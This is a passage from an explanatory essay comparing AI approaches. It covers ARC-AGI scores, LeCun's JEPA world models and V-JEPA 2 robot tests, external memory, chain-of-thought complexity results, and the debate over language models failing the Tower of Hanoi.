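| HRM | 2.0% | Semi-private | about $1.70 |
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |

*ARC-AGI 2025* explains that the "semi-private" puzzles are unpublished but could have leaked, because companies' models have been tested on them. The costs also cover different things. DeepSeek's is the price charged to customers, AlexNot's covers only processor time, and those for the recursive models include training on the puzzles. Even so, AlexNot is more than a thousand times cheaper than the language model, though it solves fewer than a quarter as many puzzles.

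Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and got 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles despite its name. NVARC alone had scored 27.64% on that leaderboard, so AlexNot seems to have added about four points. (NVARC's winning score of 24.03% was on the separate private set.) That gain means the symbolic system solves some puzzles that the neural one misses. But Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, and mentions no symbolic system working alongside it.

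Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for adding more symbolic parts to AI, though they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic systems. It succeeds as a proof of concept, because its readable programs solved 16 puzzles at almost no cost, which is more than most people expected. It doesn't yet show how the method would scale to the puzzles it fails.

### What each system knows about grids in advance

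AlexNot contains the most hand-chosen knowledge, including the pattern-matchers that determine what it looks for. A program search can only find what its language can express. Another version recovers differential equations from noisy data, which suggests that the search is fairly general. But equations need different building blocks from grids, and someone has to choose them. This is a much smaller version of Cyc's problem, manageable here because Chollet restricted the puzzles to a short list of concepts.

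HRM and TRM have no built-in concept of an object or a movement, but their designers still supplied some knowledge of grids. Both systems train on hundreds of rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle and vote over the answers to such copies. In ARC Prize's tests of HRM, the copies used in training were essential, though 300 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000. Larger contest systems also build in knowledge of grids. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a transformer with "structure-aware priors" and a puzzle encoding that needs only 125 tokens.

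A general language model has the least knowledge of grids built into its design, but it probably learns the most about them in training. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that Gemini 3, given grids of digits alone, reasoned about them using ARC's own colour names, which it must have learned in training. Training on thousands of similar puzzles would make new hidden puzzles much less novel than Chollet intended, though memorised answers still couldn't explain success on them.

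By his formula, the high scores of language models don't establish high intelligence, because *E* is enormous and unknown. AlexNot's low cost doesn't establish it either, because its *P* is large. The small networks come closest to the conditions he wanted, but they solve fewer than one in ten of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One can reasonably regard efficient learning as an open problem. As a claim about what machines can do, however, the prediction that language models would stall on puzzles like these has failed on all three versions of the test.

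## Architectures with designed parts: world models, memory and structured knowledge (2021 to 2026)

Yann LeCun's case for building AI differently also starts from efficient learning, particularly how few hours people need to learn to drive. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) argues that a teenager already has a model of how the world works, learned mostly by watching, and so can tell that taking a bend too fast will end badly without trying it. The paper proposes an architecture that would give machines such a model and the parts needed to use it.

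### Six modules

| Module | What it does | Where its contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Training |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states | Training |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | Partly the designers, partly training |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for better ones | A search method, plus a trained shortcut |
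| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Experience |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Left open |

The cost module has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, which assigns a high cost to states such as overheating or a flat battery and can also encourage curiosity or standing upright. LeCun wants this part to stay fixed so that learning can't make the system drift into bad behaviour. The second part, the critic, learns from states in memory to predict future intrinsic cost. For example, a robot with 30% of its battery left has not been harmed yet, but the critic can learn that a high intrinsic cost usually follows if the robot is far from a charger.

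The configurator is the weakest part of the proposal. LeCun assumes a single world model that the system reuses for every task, so the configurator has to prepare that model for each task and break the task into subgoals. He calls it "the most mysterious" module and does not say how it would find those subgoals. This is a large gap, because breaking an unfamiliar task into steps is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

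### Planning by predicted cost

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions *a*, the world model predicts the state *s* after each one, and the cost module adds up how bad those states are:

$$s[t+1] = \text{Pred}(s[t], a[t]), \qquad F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest total *F*. Suppose a robot has two pushes to slide a full cup from position 0 to position 4, and each push can move it 1, 2 or 3 places. After each push, the cost is the remaining distance, plus 5 if the push moved the cup 3 places, which spills the drink.

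| Plan | Predicted positions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push 3, then 1 | 3, 4 | 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 |
| Push 1, then 3 | 1, 4 | 3 + 0 + 5 = 8 |
| Push 2, then 1 | 2, 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Push 2, then 2 | 2, 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The robot chooses the last plan but carries out only its first push, then looks again. If the cup stuck to the table and moved only one place, the robot plans again from position 1. The best plan is now to push 2 and then 1. Engineers call this model-predictive control. They usually write the model by hand, whereas LeCun's system would learn the model and part of the cost function.

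A real robot has too many possible movements to list, so LeCun wants every module to be differentiable. The system can then calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost, and adjust the action accordingly. Because this is slow, the system can also train a faster policy to imitate the planner's choices, much as AlphaZero's network was trained to match the results of its search. MuZero also planned with a learned model, but it learned from the results of games, whereas LeCun wants the system to learn mostly from observation and only a little from rewards. LeCun (2023) later called such systems "objective-driven".

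Planning far ahead needs a hierarchy of models. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. You can predict that the cook will fetch flour and eggs, mix a batter and fry it, but you can't predict the path of the cook's hands more than a moment ahead. A high-level model would plan in coarse terms, and its predicted states would become subgoals for a more detailed model below it. LeCun described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved at the time, and he did not know whether these models could learn from video.

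### Predicting a description instead of the pixels

LeCun doesn't want the world model to predict images. Suppose a video shows a car approaching a fork in the road. The car may go left or right, and a network that has to predict a single set of future frames tends to blur the two outcomes together. It also uses capacity to predict how the leaves on roadside trees will move, which is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

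LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the earlier clip *x* into a vector *s*ₓ, and another turns the later clip *y* into a vector *s*ᵧ. A predictor then tries to get from the first vector to the second. Its error is

$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \text{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

where *D* measures distance and *z* stands for whatever *x* can't reveal, such as 0 for left and 1 for right. The encoders can leave out the leaves, because nothing in the system has to redraw them.

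But this freedom also lets both encoders output the same vector for every clip. The predictor is then always right, but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because the pixels are fixed. LeCun therefore adds three requirements to accurate prediction: *s*ₓ should carry as much information as possible about *x*, *s*ᵧ should do the same for *y*, and *z* should carry as little as possible. Without the limit on *z*, the system could encode all of *s*ᵧ in it.

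VICReg, a method that LeCun developed with colleagues in 2021, enforces the requirements on the encoders with two penalties. Take four clips and vectors of just two numbers:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes, neither number varies |
| Redundant | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Yes, the second number repeats the first |
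| Informative | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | None |

Meta's V-JEPA 2, the best-known JEPA for video, prevents collapse in another way. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hide parts of a video and train the network to minimise

$$\lVert P(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here the encoder *E* computes a description of the visible parts *x*, and the predictor *P* estimates the description of the hidden parts, whose positions are Δᵧ. The target description comes from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. The stop-gradient (sg) prevents training from reducing the error by changing the target directly.

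This formula has no *z*, so V-JEPA 2 lacks the part meant to represent left and right as separate futures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a probabilistic JEPA that could represent several futures, but only theory and toy experiments support it so far. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) also points out that predicting descriptions does not by itself make a network ignore texture or recover physical quantities.

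### Why LeCun rejects symbols too

In LeCun's architecture, people design the modules and the connections between them, but the system learns nearly everything inside the modules except the intrinsic cost. He opposes relying on language models, and his emphasis on learning leads him to oppose symbolic AI too. Training works by making small adjustments that reduce an error, and logical rules are hard to adjust that way. Most methods for hierarchical planning also need people to specify the intermediate actions, which LeCun thinks the system should learn. In his design, the system reasons by searching for actions and explanations with a low cost, and no module applies rules of logic.

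LeCun concedes that small adjustments may not help with a choice such as turning left or right at a fork, which has no halfway option, and that the actor might have to use tree search or a similar method. He expects this mostly at high levels of abstraction. A system that searches through combinations of discrete, learned options is quite close to what Newell and Simon meant by a symbol system, so LeCun's real disagreement with Marcus may be about who supplies the symbols. LeCun also leaves open whether his kind of reasoning covers everything people can do.

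### From video to robot arms

V-JEPA 2 is a partial test of the proposal. Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from its description of the current frame and the robot's movement. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, with no labels for the task or for success. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data.

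The robot received a picture of the goal. To choose a movement, the planner sampled 800 candidates, kept those whose predicted result best matched the goal, sampled again around them, and repeated this for ten rounds. Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations and had trained on more than a million of them. Each figure averages ten trials in each lab:

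| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Octo is large, but the individual success rates are rough. It succeeded at picking up and placing the box far more often than at grasping it, although placing a box requires grasping it first.

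The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, after training it further on robot data. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never successfully picked up and placed either object. In the same lab, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates, which may explain some of its failures, but considering more would have made it even slower. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a planner doesn't need to predict pixels.

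It is much weaker evidence for the architecture as a whole. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one movement ahead. For tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, people supplied pictures of two intermediate goals, and the software switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did the work that LeCun assigns to the configurator and the higher levels of the hierarchy. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

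V-JEPA 2 was better at predicting what a cook would do one second later than PlausiVL, an 8-billion-parameter system built on a language model. The correct action was among V-JEPA 2's five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL. This is weak evidence about the far larger models of late 2026. The two approaches can also complement each other. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, the combination set records among systems of about 8 billion parameters at answering questions about videos.

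Later projects have mostly reused the encoder. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps it frozen and enlarges the robot predictor, while *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a predictor and a controller together on top of it. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proposes a neurosymbolic version, partly because V-JEPA 2 has to run a new search before every movement.

In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study comparing a small model with a much larger language model. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, the study claims that the small, "well-fed" model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the small model's advantage comes from its training data, the result supports better data as much as a different architecture.

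### Do errors compound?

In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that language models have a flaw that more training can't fix. They write one token at a time, and any token might take the answer off course. If each step has a probability *e* of causing an error, and errors are independent and permanent, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a 1% error rate, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time.

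The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to come together. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others. Its error rate per step is still 1%, yet it completes 99% of the tasks. Models can also notice mistakes and fix them. The table shows what happens if a model repairs nine errors out of ten:

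| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With repair, reliability still declines as tasks get longer, but the model can complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. If there is a test for a correct result, the model can also start again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 90% of the time.

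Language models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could not do this if 1% of their tokens introduced errors that were never corrected. A model that gets a 10,000-token solution right 90% of the time makes at most about one uncorrected error per 95,000 tokens. LeCun's argument is stronger where mistakes can't be detected or can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass.

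His own architecture has the same problem, because a world model that predicts several steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next. Assran and colleagues say that the build-up of errors limits long-range planning, and they trained their model on two-step predictions to reduce it. In one test, the robot needed to move about 10 centimetres, but the movement its model scored as best was only about 5 centimetres. The robot could still reach its goal because it observed the scene again after every movement. A language model gets similar feedback when it runs its code and reads the error message. The argument is therefore a reason to add feedback, but not a reason to prefer JEPA to a language model that also has it.

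### AMI Labs and an elastic term

AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion. It has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, described the company as being in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The main evidence for its approach is therefore the published research. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but found current models brittle.

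At a conference in Paris in July, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). JEPA has not yet shown a child's efficiency. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, assuming 11 hours a day. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as much video, and its robot version still grasped a box in only a quarter of trials. This suggests that video alone doesn't explain why children learn so fast, though the comparison is a little unfair because children also touch things and the robot had one low-resolution camera.

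Researchers also complain that "world model" can mean almost anything. According to 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks and that nobody has settled what such a model should represent. Transformer reports that AMI's own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would use the label to raise money.

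Which systems count as world models depends on the definition. If a world model has to predict the effects of actions, V-JEPA 2 became one only after training on robot video. Google's Genie 3, which generates explorable scenes from text, responds to simple actions such as walking and jumping, but its scenes last only a few minutes. The start-up World Labs says such generators show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. By a looser definition, language models may contain world models too, since researchers have found traces of a game board inside a network trained only on lists of moves.

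### Drexler's graphs of vectors

A JEPA keeps its knowledge in its weights, where nobody can look up an individual fact. In 2021, Eric Drexler's report *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* proposed keeping knowledge outside the network, in a huge shared library that machines would read from and write to. Its entries would be "quasilinguistic neural representations" (QNRs), graphs with a learned vector attached to each part.

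Cyc would express the sentence "The surgeon operated on the child" with a fixed symbol for each concept. In Drexler's scheme, the graph would record who did what to whom, while the vector for the surgeon could also hold shades of meaning, such as the surgeon's speciality or the writer's confidence in the claim. Training could adjust these vectors gradually, which it can't do with words from a fixed list.

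The vectors also allow inexact matching. Logic programs merge compatible descriptions using an operation called unification, but the symbols have to match. Drexler proposed a version that needs only compatible vectors. Suppose one entry records that a surgeon operated on somebody on Tuesday, and another that a doctor at a certain hospital operated on the child. "Surgeon" and "doctor" have compatible vectors, so the system could merge the entries into a more specific one. If one entry had Tuesday and the other Friday, the poor match would suggest that they conflict or describe different surgeries. The reverse of unification generalises from two entries by finding what they have in common.

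Such a library would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for representations with reusable parts, while training would supply what the parts mean. It would also avoid Cyc's bottleneck, because networks could translate existing text into graphs. But Drexler's report is a proposal, and there is no large working system to test it. A person could see from the graph which part is the surgeon and still not know everything its vector encodes. Ordinary text has also become a stronger alternative since 2021, because language models now read it well enough to use plain documents as their library, and people can read those too.

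### Memory outside the weights

A language model with fixed weights can't store new facts in them, but a separate memory, whether or not it is a graph, can add a fact in one step, and people can inspect, correct or delete the entry. LeCun's short-term memory would compare a query with stored keys and blend the matching values, as attention does, but it could also store new entries.

A memory can also reduce the size of the network. In December 2021 DeepMind introduced RETRO, a language model that searched a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it was working on. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. DeepMind chose the database and the search method, but the network learned how to use the retrieved passages.

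The simplest memory now in use is a folder of files. If a user mentions that Ann has moved to Leeds, the model writes a note, and the software around the model makes it available in later conversations. A person can read the note, but it helps only if the system finds it when needed. If the user later asks which friends live in Yorkshire, the system needs the note about Ann, which mentions Leeds but not Yorkshire.

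Google researchers took the opposite approach in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time*, which appeared at the end of 2024. Their memory is a small network *M* that keeps learning while people use the model. For each new piece of text, it receives a key *k* and a value *v*, and adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\lVert M(k) - v \rVert^2$$

A surprising input produces a large error, which causes a large change to the memory's weights, while a separate setting lets old memories fade. People design the memory and its learning rule, but its contents are spread across the weights, so a particular fact is much harder to find or delete than a line in a file.

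GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply when the software carried forward the model's hidden reasoning as well as its notes. This change required no new kind of network, which weakens the argument that poor memory calls for a new architecture, at least for facts and plans. Skills are harder to store this way. A violinist can write down what a teacher said but still has to practice, and a model with fixed weights may face a similar limit.

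### A general learner with a built-in teacher

One theory of how human brains keep learning throughout life resembles LeCun's design. In Asterisk, former DeepMind scientist Adam Marblestone explains how Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and produces the rewards and other signals that determine what the first system learns.

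On this view, evolution specified the brain's goals in much more detail than its knowledge. Squirrels pay attention to acorns and human babies to faces, although their cortexes are built in much the same way. The steering subsystem has its own simple visual system, which can detect faces and threats before the cortex has learned what they are.

Many human motives depend on ideas that evolution couldn't have anticipated. People feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no gene can contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that the learning subsystem contains many "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. Laughter, for example, might begin as an innate response to mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before the response, and over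 the years those patterns can come to include jokes and awkward conversations.

LeCun's cost module is divided in the same way. His intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering subsystem, and his critic, which learns to predict that cost, is roughly a Thought Assessor. Byrnes, however, expects hundreds or thousands of separate predictions. He shares LeCun's view that today's language models won't scale to general intelligence.

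Some evidence suggests that the brain has a complicated built-in teacher. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where such a teacher would need them. But those regions also control hormones, temperature and breathing, which could require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the area where the fly learns associations. This fits the idea of many specialised teaching signals better than that of a single reward. Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms, and expects testing them to take large brain-mapping projects.

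If the theory is right, it supports a different kind of explicit structure from Cyc's rules or Drexler's graphs. Designers would let a general learner acquire knowledge and focus on what to reward. Language-model developers already do some of this when they choose a training objective and reward correct code. Marblestone thinks AI research has explored these training signals much less than architectures and learning rules. He also told Transformer that the brain's built-in biases may help mainly with things that matter in the human world, so they may be of little use in a machine that predicts how proteins fold.

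## Written reasoning, tools and surrounding software (2022 to 2026)

Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026 without a configurator, a library of graphs or a hardwired steering subsystem. Developers mostly kept the transformer but had the model write out its reasoning, run programs and keep files. These additions supply some of what advocates of explicit structure ask for, and they also compensate for a limit of the transformer.

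### A fixed number of layers

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and a prompt says to swap the first and third cups, then the third and fourth, then the first and second, and so on. The effect of each swap depends on where the ball is at that point, so a person would follow the list in order. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do that, because it has the same number of layers for 5 swaps as for 5,000, and information can only move up from one layer to the next.

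One layer could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, all in parallel, and the next could combine the pairs into fours, so 1,000 swaps would take about 10 layers. But a longer list would need more layers, and the model has a fixed number.

With a chain of thought, the model writes the ball's position after every swap, such as "third, fourth, fourth". Each pass reads the last position and only has to carry out one swap, so the network works as a loop without needing more layers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that prompting a large model to write steps like these made it much better at arithmetic and other multi-step problems.

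Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the loop adds. The answer depends on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length *n*:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
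| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The general result is

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens. TIME is the set that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in the stated number of steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. The left side means *t* tokens are enough to imitate *t* steps of any program. The right side means *t* tokens can't do much more than *t*² steps of work.

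In the proof, each token records one step of the Turing machine, and attention has to retrieve the relevant earlier step. Merrill and Sabharwal represent a number *x* by the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find the matching entry. For 2 and 3 the dot product is 0.990, but for 100 and 101 it is only about five billionths less than 1.

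The proof therefore assumes idealised attention, which ignores everything except the best match. It also assumes numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text, and two small changes to the standard design. The upper limits hold with or without those changes. The claim that a transformer can't track the cups without writing also rests on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but that was unproven when the paper appeared. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and others that a chain of thought lets a transformer of fixed precision and depth solve inherently sequential problems.

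These theorems remove one argument for explicit structure, which is that a transformer can't in principle run an arbitrary algorithm. They show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a real network will follow the algorithm reliably.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the argument about reliability has centred on a nineteenth-century puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The number of moves *M* is therefore

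$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,048,575 with twenty. The solution gets long quickly, but each move is easy to find. On every other turn, starting with the first, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. On the remaining turns, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

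In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models on this puzzle and three others. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, asked for a complete list of moves, and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models did well with a few disks and began to fail at seven or eight, and then their accuracy dropped to almost zero. Near that point they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens.

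Two further results seemed more damaging. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, although the first 50 moves should be equally easy in both cases for a player who follows the rule. Marcus called the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs".

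### Replies and retests

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, began partly as a joke. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and an early version contained mistakes. The paper's three main objections still deserve separate answers, because some held up much better than others.

Lawsen's first argument was that the models reached their output limit, or stopped because they expected to reach it. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the failures began at seven or eight. A length limit also can't easily explain an observation by Shojaee and colleagues that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

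The second objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple marked the models wrong for failing to solve it. The revised paper drops those cases and adds that the models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 crossings.

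Lawsen's last objection was that listing moves is a poor test of understanding. Several models, when asked, wrote a correct program to print the solution for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integration exam doesn't want students to use software. That is fair if the question is whether a network can carry out a long procedure itself, but it does little to show whether a system that can write and run programs is generally intelligent. The Hanoi program is also in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence that a model could devise a new algorithm.

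Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, restarting each time from the latest position, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, size alone was a poor guide to difficulty. The model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but the hardest case was five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work.

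The next generation of models had the same problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Performance again dropped sharply, often by more than 50 percentage points, once a puzzle passed a certain size. Those models are now about a year old.

### Sharp drops from small errors

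Utsho and colleagues assume that a system that really follows an algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that relies on rules of thumb would fail abruptly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a reason to doubt this. They suggest that attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long text, and that the model picks a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, with two main ways to go wrong, the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

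$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where *r* measures the noise. If *c* is the number of Hanoi moves and *r* is 1 in 10,000 (a value chosen only for illustration), the results are:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

Only the length of the task changes between six disks and eight, so the apparent collapse need not be a failure of reasoning. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a gradual decline in accuracy as moves are added looks like a sudden drop when plotted against disks. Utsho and colleagues make a similar calculation to explain why small errors compound on this puzzle, and it undercuts their own test.

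Raju and Netrapalli compared the full formula, which has two adjustable numbers, with the results of about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models. The formula fitted most of the results very well, but it failed completely in one case and missed systematically in some others. It fitted better than the assumption behind LeCun's argument about compounding mistakes, which is that every token has the same independent chance of error.

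Accumulating noise also explains why the models Apple tested gained nothing from being told the algorithm, since knowing the rule doesn't prevent errors in carrying it out. It explains less well why Claude failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10, because the text before move 50 should be about the same length in both cases. Some of the failures may therefore come from choosing the wrong procedure, as Apple's team thought.

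If small errors cause most of the failures, software around the model should be able to catch them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed all 1,048,575 moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Its software asks the model for one step per call, discards answers that look unreliable, and repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other.

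The arithmetic of voting shows why this works. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers happen to agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With *p* = 99% and no voting, a run of a million steps would essentially never succeed. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 34%, and with a lead of four, it is about 99%. But the votes have to be reasonably independent, and somebody has to know how to divide the task into steps that a model can judge one at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the current position is enough to choose the next move, but writing a book or running a company is harder to divide into such steps.

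### A robot that stacks blocks

Marcus found further support in a robot experiment, writing in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that it "very much vindicates" Apple's paper and shows that a hybrid generalises far better. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems for making a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. The first, π0, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The second is a neurosymbolic system that detects the blocks, works out a plan with a classical symbolic planner, and carries out each step with a small trained network. π0 trained on 300 examples, half of them complete games with three blocks. The neurosymbolic system trained on only 50 examples of stacking and inferred the rules from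 them, with the help of labels that people had assigned to the transitions between states.

| | One move | Three blocks (7 moves) | Four blocks (15 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic system | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| π0, told only to play the game | 87% | 34% | 0% |
| π0, given a correct plan step by step | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The neurosymbolic system also trained in 34 minutes rather than about 40 hours, and used roughly an eightieth of the energy.

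The last row is the most informative about planning. This version of π0 had a perfect plan and still never finished a game, so poor planning can't be the reason it failed. Duggan and colleagues say that the failures came mainly from clumsy execution, such as missing a block and failing again on the next try. The success rates for single moves are consistent with this. If a robot gets each move right 87% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete seven moves in a row 38% of the time, close to the observed 34%. (The errors were not fully independent, since most failures came early in the game.) The same calculation for the neurosymbolic system gives 93%, close to its 95%. On three blocks, then, the gap between the two systems is about what one would expect from more reliable execution of single moves alone.

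With four blocks, π0 failed to generalise. Independent errors would have left it with a success rate of about 12%, but it scored zero and seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks. The symbolic planner avoided this failure. Even the version of π0 with the correct plan made the same mistake, which suggests that training had tied its movements to one particular game.

In this comparison, the official training software for π0 applied a conversion meant for absolute positions, although Duggan and colleagues' data recorded relative movements. They kept this default setting and report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

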